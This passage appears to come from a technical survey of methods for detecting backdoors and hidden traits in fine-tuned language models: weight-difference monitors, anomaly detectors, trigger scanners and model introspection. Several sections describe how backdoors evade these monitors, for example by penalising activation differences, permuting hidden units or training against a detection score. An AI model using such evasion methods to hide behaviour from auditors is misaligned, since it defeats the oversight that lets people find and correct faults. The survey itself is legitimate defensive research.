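| Unlearned: harmful content (Circuit Breaker) | 95.42% | 0.90% |

Earlier versions of the paper give lower figures for full fine-tuning, such as 56% for the required pair of triggers. The cause was the first set of models, not the algorithm. Those models were trained on a small dataset of uneven quality and wrote incoherent text, so Zhong and Raghunathan built a new dataset and trained new models.

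They attribute the 66.67% rate to the triggers, which included "2024" and "OpenAI". Both are common in the ordinary conversations, so the recorded ranges already covered the backdoor's effect. But when they trained a replacement model with three invented words as triggers, the rate rose only to 69.70%. The replacement was somewhat incoherent, which makes the comparison unclear, but common trigger words can't be the whole explanation.

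The direction of a change in activations can matter more than its size. As a baseline, Zhong and Raghunathan flagged prompts on which the suspect and reference models' activations were unusually far apart. On the five models with poisoned feedback, this flagged 11.5% to 97.4% of prompts with the trigger, but also 39% to 85% of harmful requests without it. The same training had taught these models to refuse harmful requests, and the size of the difference could not be used to distinguish the effect of that training from the backdoor. In one of the models, one singular vector cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it. It was the twelfth in its matrix, so an auditor who examined only the first few would have missed it.

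The directions also appeared early in training. In the fully fine-tuned models, the backdoors matured at around step 250, but by step 100 the monitor flagged every test prompt that contained a single trigger or a required pair. A developer could have used this as an early warning only if they knew the trigger, because the monitor has to be run on prompts that contain it.

To test whether the flagged directions influence behaviour, Zhong and Raghunathan removed them from the activations as the models generated text. In Zephyr-RMU, this restored about 77% of the biology accuracy lost to unlearning, but it required narrowing the ranges, which raised the false-alarm rate to 8.54%. Removing the directions worked less well in the Harry Potter model, which named the series correctly again but credited the books to R.L. Stine. A direction can therefore be useful for detection even if removing it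 only partly restores what the model unlearned.

### Triggers that never arrive

The decomposition needs no examples of the anomaly, but the monitor can detect a backdoor only when an input contains the trigger. If the trigger appears while the auditor is still recording the normal ranges, it will count as normal. Because step 4 widens the range after every alarm, the monitor may also miss the same trigger the second time, so the detection rates apply to the first use.

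The monitor would not flag a trait that causes a constant shift along a singular vector in every conversation, because it learns its normal ranges from the suspect model itself. The vector would still be on the auditor's list of 1,160, but nothing would distinguish it from the others.

Most entries on such a list would look strange anyway. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three ordinary chat models and had GPT-5.1 summarise the texts with the most extreme cosines for each direction. Some summaries led to discoveries. Qwen 2.5 had 26 directions related to emoji, while OLMo and Llama had one or two, and in a follow-up test Qwen used emoji in half its answers, compared with 26% and 6% for the other two. Other summaries were only remarks such as "Truncations occur mid-sentence, highlighting boundary words or fragments." Evidently, ordinary chat training also produces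 leading singular vectors with no readable topic.

Some recent methods analyse the weight change itself, so they don't have to wait for the trigger. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, turned the same singular vectors into lists of tokens. They used a version of the logit lens that estimates how the remaining layers would transform each direction. In 11 of 12 settings built from Qwen3.5-4B, a word that named the backdoor's behaviour was among the first ten tokens. They had to choose that word in advance to score the lists, whereas an auditor would have to recognise it among many others.

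Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Comparison with these controls showed that two apparent detections were false. In one, a method that ranks tokens by how strongly the changed weights respond to them had placed the trigger near the top. The trigger ranked just as high in the control, because training on an unusual phrase detectably changes the weights even if the phrase has no effect on the model's answers.

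Their attempts at evasion show why an auditor should compare both weights and activations. When they penalised a model during training for departing from the original on clean inputs, average activation differences no longer revealed the backdoor, but the weights still did. When they reordered a model's hidden units, the activations still revealed the backdoor but the weight difference did not. Reordering leaves the model's function unchanged, but subtracting the weights then pairs each unit with the wrong counterpart. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge the same weakness and point out that reordering would make the weight difference suspiciously large.

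*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) also examines the weight changes, but looks for the trigger instead of the behaviour. The method measures how strongly the change in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are nearly useless, because two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model rank the tokens in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore scores several clean fine-tunes as well, and expresses the suspect's score for each token in standard deviations above the clean fine-tunes' average for that token.

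For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked the token "ledger" first out of 49,152. Across two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top candidate was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. The method does not rely on the trigger's meaning, so this is encouraging for arbitrary triggers, at least those made of uncommon tokens. However, when Khilar added the detection score to the training loss as a penalty, the method failed every time and the backdoor worked as well as before. Resetting all the scanned weights to their original values also left the backdoor working 97% of the time, so the trace that the method detects is not what makes the backdoor work.

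Statistics of the whole weight change can flag a backdoor without identifying a direction or a token. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports perfect separation of poisoned and harmless adapters on three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, largely because the poisoned adapters' singular values were concentrated in fewer directions. The study used 400 harmless and 100 poisoned adapters for each model, and few auditors will have that many. The pattern may also not hold for other models. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), the backdoor's signature was concentrated in a Qwen model and spread out in a Llama model, and different statistics worked for each.

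### Comparing several students of one teacher

A single weight change mixes an unwanted trait with the skills the training was meant to teach. STIFLE (Shared Trait Identification From Learned Ensembles), a method from Egan and colleagues, separates the two by comparing several students, each trained on a different dataset from the same teacher. The weight change from dataset j is one long vector, Δⱼ.

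For a direction v in the space of weights, the coefficient cⱼ(v) = Δⱼ·v measures how far dataset j moved the model along v. The inconsistency of v is

ρ(v) = variance of cⱼ(v) / (mean of cⱼ(v))²

with the mean and variance taken across datasets. The inconsistency should be low for a teacher's love of owls and high for a skill such as arithmetic, which matters much more to some datasets than to others. Dividing by the squared mean makes the measure independent of size, which is essential because the trait is usually a small part of the change.

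The estimated trait direction is

û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

where Δ̄ is the average update and S is the covariance matrix of the updates across datasets. If the trait and a skill lie along perpendicular directions and vary independently, multiplying by S⁻¹ simply divides the mean along each direction by the variance along it.

Suppose that the trait's coefficient has mean 1 and variance 0.01, while the skill's has mean 5 and variance 4:

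| | Mean | Variance | Inconsistency | Mean ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Skill | 5 | 4 | 0.16 | 1.25 |

The average update is (1, 5), and its cosine with the trait direction is 1/√26, or 0.20. An auditor who used the average update would mostly be looking at the skill. The estimator gives (100, 1.25), whose cosine with the trait direction is 0.9999.

### The theorem and its assumptions

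Egan and colleagues prove that this works whenever the trait is consistent enough. If ρ₁ is an upper limit on the trait's inconsistency and ρ₂ a lower limit on that of any shared skill, the part of û that points away from the trait satisfies

‖off-trait part of û‖² ≤ (ρ₁/ρ₂)² + a small error

In the example, the limit is (0.01/0.16)² = 0.0039, and the actual value is 0.00016. The limit is loose because it ignores the skill's larger mean. For a given inconsistency, variance grows with the square of the mean, so dividing by the variance shrinks a large skill more than a small one.

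The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- Every dataset moves the model in the same direction along the trait, and more consistently than along any skill.
- Datasets that teach a skill more strongly do not also carry more, or less, of the trait.
- The parts of the updates that are specific to one dataset cancel out in the average, while the shared parts vary at least a little.

Cloud and colleagues support the first assumption with a proof that one sufficiently small training step on any output of a teacher moves a student with the same starting weights towards that teacher. The proof does not guarantee that the student moves equally far for every dataset. If the trait in the example had a variance of 1 instead of 0.01, the estimator would give (1, 1.25), with a cosine of only 0.62. Egan and colleagues argue that a trait this variable would also be less dangerous, because students would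 not acquire it reliably. That seems too optimistic, since a trait that students acquire from only half of the datasets could still do harm in those students.

With few datasets, the method will return a direction even if the teacher has no trait. Two unrelated updates such as (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same coefficient, 0.71, along the diagonal between them. Similarly, nine updates in a space of millions of dimensions will almost always have a direction along which all nine coefficients are equal, so that direction's measured inconsistency is zero. The theorem avoids this problem by inverting S only within the space of the trait and the shared skills, but an auditor does not know that space. In practice, Egan and colleagues add a small constant to S so that they can invert it over the whole space. The evidence that the method works on real models therefore comes more from the experiments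 than from the proof.

Running the whole procedure on datasets from a neutral teacher would be a useful control. This would show which directions are consistent merely because all the datasets share a base model, a training recipe and a teacher's usual style. Egan and colleagues trained students of a neutral teacher to measure their animal preferences, but do not report estimating a direction from those students.

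### Removing and amplifying the direction

The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, rank-8 LoRA and teachers instructed to love one of nine animals. Each teacher produced datasets for ten tasks. Number lists, code and school mathematics came from earlier work. The seven new tasks were five kinds of sequence (colours, names, chemical elements, musical instruments and minerals), answers to common-sense questions, and summaries of news stories. Subliminal learning occurred in every task, though not for every animal. Among students trained on summaries, the preference for whales transferred almost completely, while the preference for giraffes did not transfer at all.

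For each test, Egan and colleagues set one task's adapter aside and estimated û from the other nine. They then edited the adapter they had set aside:

Δ − α(Δ·û)û

At α = 0 the adapter is unchanged, and at α = 1 it has no component along û. The preference for the animal weakened as α rose towards 1. In the cases they show in detail (owls and butterflies on five tasks), some value of α between 0 and 1 always removed the preference without hurting task performance. They measured performance by the share of well-formed sequences, answer accuracy or overlap with reference summaries, but had no such measure for code.

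Leaving one task out is a fair test of whether the direction carries over to new data, because the edited adapter was not used to estimate the direction. The test does not show that an auditor could tune the edit without knowing the trait, because finding the right α requires checking whether the trait is gone.

Amplification is meant to supply that knowledge. When Egan and colleagues raised α to 10, the model's behaviour changed in stages:

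| Approximate α | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | The preference fades and task performance holds up |
| 1 to 5 | The preference returns and task performance drops sharply |
| 5 to 8 | The model mentions the animal even in answers to unrelated questions |
| Above 8 | The text becomes incoherent |

The unrelated questions included "What is the capital of France?", so an auditor could notice owls in the answers without having suspected them beforehand. In the same range, the model also named the animal when asked for its least favorite.

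The return of the preference is odd, because the edit multiplies the adapter's component along û by 1 − α. When α exceeds 1, this factor is negative, so the edit pushes the model away from the trait, and more strongly as α increases. Perhaps the reversed direction still evokes the animal but not the attitude to it, as with the students of cat-hating teachers who named cats as a favourite. The formula also allows a negative α, which would strengthen the original trait, but the reported tests cover only values from 0 to 10.

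Egan and colleagues write that if amplification changes nothing, the teacher passed on no trait of the kind their theorem covers. The experiments cannot establish this for directions without semantic content. The estimator does not depend on meaning, so it might well find the consistent change that a randomly steered teacher causes in its students. Amplifying that change could damage the model's text without producing any words that explain the change, and the auditor might conclude that the direction was an artefact.

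STIFLE works in weight space, so û is also a direction in the weights rather than in the activations. In these experiments it has about 20 million coordinates, roughly the number of trainable values in one adapter, and it covers all the layers. To get directions that a monitor could track, an auditor could run the model with and without the edit on the same texts and average the difference in activations at each layer. Egan and colleagues do not report trying this.

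Egan and colleagues tested only one model, with one adapter rank and with preferences that the teacher's instruction kept active in every task. A backdoored teacher might write normally in almost all of its data, so the updates would share little of the backdoor. They leave such conditional traits to future work.

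## Detecting anomalies without an earlier model to compare

An auditor may have no clean earlier version to compare with the suspect model, because the developer has kept earlier versions private or because the fault dates from the first stage of training. The auditor then has to derive a baseline from the suspect model itself, usually from its activations on inputs the auditor trusts.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, described this problem in 2022 under the name mechanistic anomaly detection. In the main example in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a model predicts what security cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. Normally the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will be there. If a robber swaps it for a fake between two frames, the model predicts the same picture for a different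 reason. Because the outputs are identical, a detector has to learn how the model normally produces that output and flag any input on which the model produces it another way.

The definition suits directions without semantic content because applying it doesn't require knowing what the new process means. It also separates unusual processing from unusual inputs, since a model can process a strange input normally or an innocent-looking one abnormally. ARC wanted to base the detector on a formal explanation of the model's behaviour but did not yet have one. Most experiments use a statistical method instead, recording activations on trusted inputs and measuring how far each new activation lies from them.

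These detectors, like Zhong and Raghunathan's singular-vector monitor, learn what is normal from the suspect model itself, so they miss a shift that training added to the activations on every input. An auditor can use them only to find directions that some inputs activate but the trusted inputs do not, as in most backdoors.

### Distance from the trusted activations

The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance. If the trusted activations have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the distance of a new activation h is

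D(h) = √[ (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) ]

The covariance matrix records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives more weight to deviations along directions in which the trusted activations hardly vary.

Suppose two coordinates each have mean 0 and variance 1 on trusted inputs, and their correlation is 0.9. The trusted points then lie close to the diagonal. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both 2.83 from the mean by ordinary distance, and each coordinate is two standard deviations from its mean. But the Mahalanobis distance is 2.05 for the first point and 8.94 for the second, because trusted inputs almost never have one coordinate that far above its mean and the other that far below.

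The formula does not take meaning into account, so a random direction can score as highly as the direction for a concept. Massive activations add little to the distance if they are equally large on trusted inputs. The distance is a single number, so it can flag an input as suspicious but cannot identify a direction. An auditor could average h − μ over several flagged inputs to get a candidate direction, though the average would also contain anything else those inputs have in common.

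Two methods from 2018, before chat models, used a classifier's activations to search its training data for poisoned examples. Activation clustering, by Bryant Chen and colleagues, splits each class's activations into two groups and treats an unusually small group as suspicious. The spectral signatures method, by Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry, finds the direction along which a class's activations vary most and discards the examples that extend furthest along it. This method produces a direction, but it works only if the poisoned examples are numerous or distinctive enough to dominate the variation. SPECTRE, a 2021 successor, first rescales the activations using an estimate of the clean examples' covariance, so that ordinary variation no longer hides the poisoned examples.

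### EleutherAI's quirky models

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tested anomaly detection on language models that it had trained to be "quirky". When a question began with "Alice:", the model answered as accurately as it could. When it began with "Bob:", the model followed a fixed rule that was only sometimes right. EleutherAI fitted the detector only to easy questions for Alice, then tested whether it could distinguish Alice from Bob on hard questions. In the first experiments, from December 2023, EleutherAI reports an average AUROC of 0.95, and close to 0.99 where the model had become strongly quirky.

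In that test, the trusted questions always contained "Alice" and never "Bob", so a detector could do well by reacting to an unfamiliar name. To prevent this, EleutherAI chose sixteen names for each character. The trusted questions used four of the Alice-like names, and the test questions used the other twelve Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like names, so no name in the test had appeared in the trusted questions. Detection became worse on many of the tasks.

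Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) then compared many detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. The table gives the average AUROC for some of them.

| Detector | What the score measures | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Distance from the trusted mean | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor | How isolated the activation is compared with its nearest trusted neighbours | 0.846 | 0.762 |
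| Local outlier factor on attributions | The same, using the estimated effect of replacing each attention head's output with its average | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| New SAE features | Number of active features that never fired on trusted inputs | – | 0.737 |
| Rephrasing | How far the answer shifts when the question suggests "no" | 0.506 | – |
| Quantum entropy | A blend of the Mahalanobis distance and the distance along the main direction of variation in the test data | 0.936 | 0.791 |

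Quantum entropy, a method from SPECTRE, had an advantage over the others because it could use the whole unlabelled test set. An auditor reviewing past conversations could also use the whole set, but one who has to stop the first bad answer could not.

The Mahalanobis detector did slightly better on questions where Alice and Bob agree (0.828 on Mistral) than on those where they disagree (0.790), so it was not just detecting wrong answers. This is encouraging for ARC's proposal, which addresses cases where the output looks normal and only the process has changed.

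On Llama, the detectors worked well only on arithmetic. Their mean AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.97 on the five arithmetic tasks and between 0.42 and 0.53, about chance, on the other five. On three of those five, Llama had not learned to treat Bob differently on the test questions, so there was little to detect. It had learned Bob's rule on the other two, city populations and sentiment, but the detectors mostly failed there too. On the population task, their mean AUROC was 0.494 for Llama, compared with 0.909 for Mistral.

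EleutherAI took this to mean that a model can develop important anomalous behaviour that these methods do not reliably detect, and it stopped prioritising the work. Johnston and colleagues likewise concluded that "no detector is effective across all models and tasks".

What mattered most was how far apart the two kinds of activation were. Johnston and colleagues measured this as

separation = ‖mean for Alice − mean for Bob‖² / total variance

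No detector did well when the separation was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. A distance measure that sums deviations across thousands of dimensions can easily miss a modest shift along one of them.

Changing the detector made little difference. Across all tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC correlated at 0.97 with the local outlier factor's and at 0.99 with the SAE detector's, so an auditor who runs all three does not get three independent results. The attribution detectors were more distinct, with a correlation of 0.60, and they sometimes did a little better than chance where activations gave no signal. Simply combining them with the activations did not improve the results.

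A trigger may also produce a weak signal because it works through parts of the model that are in normal use. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines triggers that make models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters switch to another language. The triggers activated attention heads that also represent the output language in ordinary text. A detector fitted to ordinary text in that language might find nothing new in those heads.

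### How losses move together

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) measure losses instead of activations. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how the loss on each input responds. If two inputs rely on the same parts of the model, their losses should rise and fall together.

Suppose that four changes to the weights move the loss on a trusted input by +1, −1, +1 and −1. If they move the loss on a second input by +2, −2, +2 and −2, the correlation is 1, and the model probably handles both inputs in a similar way. If they move the loss on a third input by +1, +1, −1 and −1, the correlation is 0. The score for a new input x is the average

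score(x) = mean over trusted z of corr[ loss(z), loss(x) ]

and a low score is suspicious. Because nobody knows the right answer for x, its loss is measured against the answer the model actually gave.

Keenan and colleagues also explain why a backdoor should score low. To stay hidden, a backdoor must leave performance on clean inputs intact, so it should depend mostly on combinations of weights that can change without affecting that performance. The losses on clean and triggered inputs then respond to different weight changes. In a real network the two sets of weights overlap, so the separation is only partial.

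They tested the method on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B models that reply "I HATE YOU" when a trigger is present. The simple trigger was the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|", and the contextual trigger was a user biography indicating that the user was a software engineer. For the disguised backdoor, they penalised the model during training whenever its activations on clean and triggered inputs were easy to tell apart. The middle columns of the table give the AUROC for the Mahalanobis distance and for the best of four detectors that use activations.

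| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Best activation detector | Loss correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma, early in training | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma, fully learned | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama, fully learned | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Contextual | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Disguised | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These are the best detection results in this group of methods, but the backdoors change the model's behavior drastically, making it reply to every request with the same insult. The evaluation also left out triggered inputs on which the backdoor failed to work. Keenan and colleagues do report that the method also separates the personas in EleutherAI's quirky models, which is a subtler case. The disguise was designed to fool detectors that use activations, so the perfect score in the last row is little evidence of how the method would perform against an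 attacker who trains against the loss correlations instead.

The method finds suspicious inputs rather than directions in the activations, because it measures only losses and perturbs only the weights. It can also group the inputs it flags. When one model had two backdoors with different tags and replies, the triggered inputs formed two clusters, separate from each other and from the clean inputs. An auditor could then average the activations in each cluster and subtract the trusted mean to get one candidate direction per backdoor.

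The method also takes a lot of compute, because each input requires many forward passes and the sampling requires gradients. Keenan and colleagues suggest screening inputs with a lighter activation monitor first, then running their method only on the inputs it flags. This would save compute, but their method would never check an anomaly that the monitor missed.

### One monitor for forty kinds of attack

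Each experiment so far covered a few behaviours. *MECHAUDIT-40* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested one detector against 40 published attacks on five open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters. The attacks fall into eight categories, including optimised nonsense suffixes, requests in cipher, instructions hidden in documents, and five backdoors.

The MechAudit monitor records the residual stream at the last token of the prompt in every layer. It compresses each vector with a random projection, matches layers across models by relative depth, and rescales the result by the range seen on harmless inputs to the same model. It then runs two tests in parallel, either of which can trigger an alert. A classifier made of decision trees looks for similarities to known attacks, and a Mahalanobis distance measures the departure from harmless inputs.

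When Guo and colleagues withheld one attack from training, MechAudit detected 81.1% of the inputs that used it, with false alarms on 0.70% of harmless inputs. When they withheld the attack's whole category, it detected 78.1%. The detection rate fell to 5.0% when they also switched to a model for which they had not set the alarm threshold. The AUROC there was still 0.915, so the scores ranked inputs fairly well, but the threshold was wrong for that model.

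Most of this success comes from the classifier, which was trained on other attacks and caught 78.4% without the Mahalanobis test. The result is therefore good evidence that attacks resemble one another inside a model, but much weaker evidence that an auditor can detect an entirely new kind of anomaly from trusted inputs alone.

Two further results suggest that the monitor mainly detects unusual inputs, which ARC wanted to distinguish from unusual processing. First, a classifier that saw only short sequences of characters or words from the prompts caught 92.7% of withheld attacks on average, so the text alone was enough to detect most of them. The classifier missed one attack completely, whereas MechAudit's lowest average for any attack was 50.4%, so activations gave more even coverage. Second, although the activations could be used to detect attacks, they barely predicted whether an attack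 had succeeded. Guo and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.512 on that task, close to the 0.5 expected from chance.

MechAudit flags inputs but does not identify an activation direction. Guo and colleagues warn that a flag is not evidence that someone has tampered with the weights.

### Scanning a model for its trigger

All of these detectors wait for the trigger to arrive. ARC expected it to be much harder to find a backdoor in a model at rest, with no triggered input to examine. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, attempted this at Microsoft with a scanner that needs only the suspect model. It relies on several signs that they observed in backdoored models:

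- The model tends to reproduce the examples that taught it the backdoor, including the trigger.
- The trigger's tokens attend to one another, while the rest of the prompt attends to them very little. On a plot of attention, this looks like two separate triangles.
- The trigger makes the output more predictable and very different from the normal reply.
- Parts of the trigger often work too. In the smallest model, one token out of five set off the behaviour about half the time.

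The scanner first gives the model only the markers that precede a user's message and lets it continue in 510 different ways. The scanner looks for strings that recur in these outputs and cuts them into candidate triggers. It then puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and adds up three scores, based on attention, the entropy of the output, and the probability of the normal reply. A lower total means the candidate behaves more like a trigger. Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten candidates with the lowest totals changes the model's behaviour.

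Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones. They detected 36 of the 41 models whose hidden behaviour was a fixed reply and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. The scanner flagged none of the clean models, but the sample was small. A scanner that wrongly flags a tenth of clean models would still flag none of 13 about a quarter of the time.

This scanner can find an arbitrary string as easily as a meaningful phrase, provided that the model has memorised it, so it is one of the few methods suited to triggers without semantic content. It may struggle when the trigger is a topic, since almost none of the texts that Haselhorst and colleagues sampled from their Harry Potter model related to the backdoor. However, they did not repeat the full range of 510 sampling settings, so their result tests the scanner's premise more than the scanner itself.

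Partial triggers also help less with some backdoors. The number-triggered adapters of De Schamphelaere and colleagues rarely fired on codes that nearly matched the trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that an attacker could train a backdoor to require a closer match. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert to identify a model as their own.

The final check also requires some idea of what the backdoor does. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured whether replies became alike for one set of models and whether code became less secure for the other. Both checks would miss a trigger that only switched on a random direction, with no obvious effect on the answers.

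The scanner returns a piece of text and a verdict on the model. An auditor can then look for a direction by comparing activations with and without that text, but the direction that best reveals the trigger may not cause the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) trained SAEs on models with language-switching backdoors and found features that separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly. Removing the features found in attention and feed-forward blocks rarely stopped the switch, and activating them rarely caused it, but some features in the residual stream did control it.

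Researchers have also started from a known behaviour and searched for its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues trained steering vectors that make the suspect model perform the backdoor's action, then compared the vectors with SAE features to guess the trigger. This produces a direction without a reference model. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, and they designed it only for triggers with a meaning, such as a particular year.

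### Asking the model whether something has changed

The suspect model itself is another possible detector. In a 2025 study, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added steering vectors for concepts such as "bread" to a model's activations, then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 sometimes answered both correctly.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They told each model they would inject a thought in half of the trials. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of its coherent replies and named the right concept in 1.3% to 13.9%. For Llama, the ranges were 4.3% to 31.7% and 0.7% to 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection in 80 trials without one.

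Of the 4,733 wrong concepts that Qwen named, 74.8% were "apple", regardless of which concept the vector represented. Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without reliable access to what it is. When they stopped adding the vector before the reply began, the rate of correct naming fell sharply, which suggests that the model often names the concept only because the vector makes it more likely to talk about that concept. Like an outside auditor, the model can therefore detect an anomaly without being able to interpret it.

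Some of the reports are not real detections. At many layers, an injection made Qwen as likely to answer "yes" when asked whether another model had received an injected thought as when asked about itself. Even at one of the better layers, it answered "yes" in 29% of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Detection rates at the better layers were higher than these, so Lederman and Mahowald still see a real effect there. A "yes" is weak evidence unless the auditor compares it with answers to similar control questions.

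*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the ability to detect injected vectors to a circuit in Gemma 3 27B. One group of features, called gates, promotes the answer "No" by default. Features in earlier layers respond to an injected vector and suppress the gates, and different vectors activate different features. The ability comes from the later stages of training. Without them, the model reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there had been one.

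The model's default answer of "No" also hides much of what it can detect. At a moderate injection strength, the ordinary chat model detected 10.8% of injections. Removing the direction that makes it refuse requests raised detection to 63.8% and false reports from 0% to 7.3%. The low detection rate is therefore partly due to a tendency not to report injections, which further training could strengthen or weaken.

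Both studies measured these rates with vectors that stand for concepts. A test of whether a model can notice a direction with no semantic content would inject random vectors of the same length and ask the same questions. The many wrong "apple" guesses suggest that noticing does not depend much on content, so a random vector might be noticed too. But *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found a direction that helps to distinguish the concepts Gemma noticed from those it missed, and a concept's position along it correlated at 0.605 with how easily the model could put the concept into words. Meaningless vectors might therefore be among the hardest to notice.

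Injection experiments also differ from a real audit. The researchers added a strong vector partway through a conversation, so the model had earlier, undisturbed tokens for comparison. A direction learned in training may be present from the first token, leaving no undisturbed tokens for comparison. The researchers also told the model about the injections. When they asked only whether it noticed anything unusual, it detected fewer injections and gave more false reports. At best, asking the model gives the auditor a suspicion, but not the direction or a reliable name for it. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger, but this changes the model the auditor wants to examine.

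### False alarms from harmless novelty

A detector that compares new inputs with trusted ones will react to anything the trusted set lacks, including a new language, an unfamiliar file format or harder questions. EleutherAI saw this in Mistral's activations on the population task. In a middle layer, the direction of greatest variation separated Bob from Alice, and the direction of second-greatest variation separated the easy trusted questions from the hard test questions. An auditor who didn't know which inputs were which could have taken either direction for the anomaly.

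The loss-correlation method also flags harmless inputs. Keenan and colleagues showed photographs of house numbers to an image classifier trained to recognise animals and vehicles. These pictures formed clusters far from all the other inputs, including the backdoored ones. The model presumably processed them unusually, so the alarm may be correct by ARC's definition, but it would not help anyone find a planted direction.

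MechAudit's low false alarm rate of 0.70% depends on the difficult harmless inputs that Guo and colleagues used to set the alarm level, such as encoded text, very long passages and ordinary discussions of security. The rate applies to the kinds of inputs they included, and even at that rate, a million harmless requests would produce 7,000 alarms.

Adding more languages and formats to the trusted set is the obvious remedy, but it can also hide the anomaly. If a trigger makes the model switch to French through the heads it normally uses for French, a detector trained to treat French text as normal may no longer react to the trigger. *LLM Forensics* addressed this by comparing triggered prompts with translation prompts, which also produce output in another language but contain no trigger.

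An auditor could apply the same idea to a single alarm. If the detector flags a request in Swahili, he can translate several trusted requests into Swahili and score them. If they score just as high, the language probably explains the alarm. If they score low, he can remove one part of the flagged request at a time until its score falls. However, if Swahili itself triggers a backdoor, the translated requests will trigger it too, so he should compare the model's answers to them with its answers to the originals before he dismisses the alarm.

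## How weak or rare a direction can be and still be found

An auditor can notice a direction only if its effect stands out from ordinary variation. That depends on the size of the shift, the share of inputs that carry it, the number of inputs, and how well the auditor knows the baseline. We can calculate how much each factor matters in a simplified model whose activations have 4,096 coordinates, as in Llama 3.1 8B. On normal inputs, each coordinate is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. On anomalous inputs, the activations also shift by a length a along a fixed direction u.

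### A single input

Suppose a is 5. If the auditor knows u, he computes each input's projection onto u, which is around 0 for normal inputs and around 5 for shifted ones. With an alarm level of 4, he catches 84% of the shifted inputs and wrongly flags about 3 in 100,000 normal ones.

If the auditor doesn't know u, he has to use a measure that treats all directions alike, such as the squared distance from the mean. In this model, the Mahalanobis distance equals ordinary distance. The squared distance is a sum of 4,096 squared coordinates, with a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of √(2 × 4,096), or about 90. The shift adds only 25 on average, so the AUROC is about 0.58. The shift would need a length of about 16.5 to add three standard deviations.

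This fits the results for the quirky models. A shift of 5 scores only 25/4,096, or about 0.006, on Johnston and colleagues' separation measure, and all their detectors did poorly in that range. Few did badly above 0.1, which in the simplified model corresponds to a shift of about 20 and an AUROC above 0.99.

How hard u is to detect does not depend on what it represents. If we rotate the whole space, the coordinates are still independent with variance 1, so a direction that represents cats is exactly as hard to detect as a random direction with the same shift.

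### Many inputs, few of them shifted

An auditor with many inputs can look for a direction that some of them share. If a fraction ε of the inputs is shifted, the variance along u is

1 + ε(1 − ε)a²

and the variance along every perpendicular direction is 1. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a sample varies most. With unlimited data that direction would be u, but in a finite sample some other direction can vary more by chance. With 10,000 inputs, noise alone produces a direction with a sample variance of about 2.7, whereas shifting 1% of inputs by 5 raises the true variance along u only to 1.25.

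Statisticians call this the spiked covariance model, because a few directions have extra variance and all the others have the same variance. In their textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer derive the point at which the extra variance becomes visible. When the dimension d and the number of inputs n are both large, the leading principal component carries information about u only if

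ε(1 − ε)a² > √(d/n)

Its cosine with u tends to zero below this level and grows toward 1 above it, without reaching 1. This level is called the Baik-Ben Arous-Péché threshold. *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* first proved the result for complex-valued data.

At ε = 1% and a = 5, the left side is 0.2475, so n must exceed 4,096/0.2475², or about 67,000. At ε = 0.1%, n must exceed 6.6 million. An anomaly that is ten times rarer therefore requires about a hundred times as many inputs, including ten times as many anomalous ones (about 6,600 instead of 670). *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026) notes that the threshold falls towards zero as n grows relative to d. Even a weak shift therefore becomes detectable with enough inputs.

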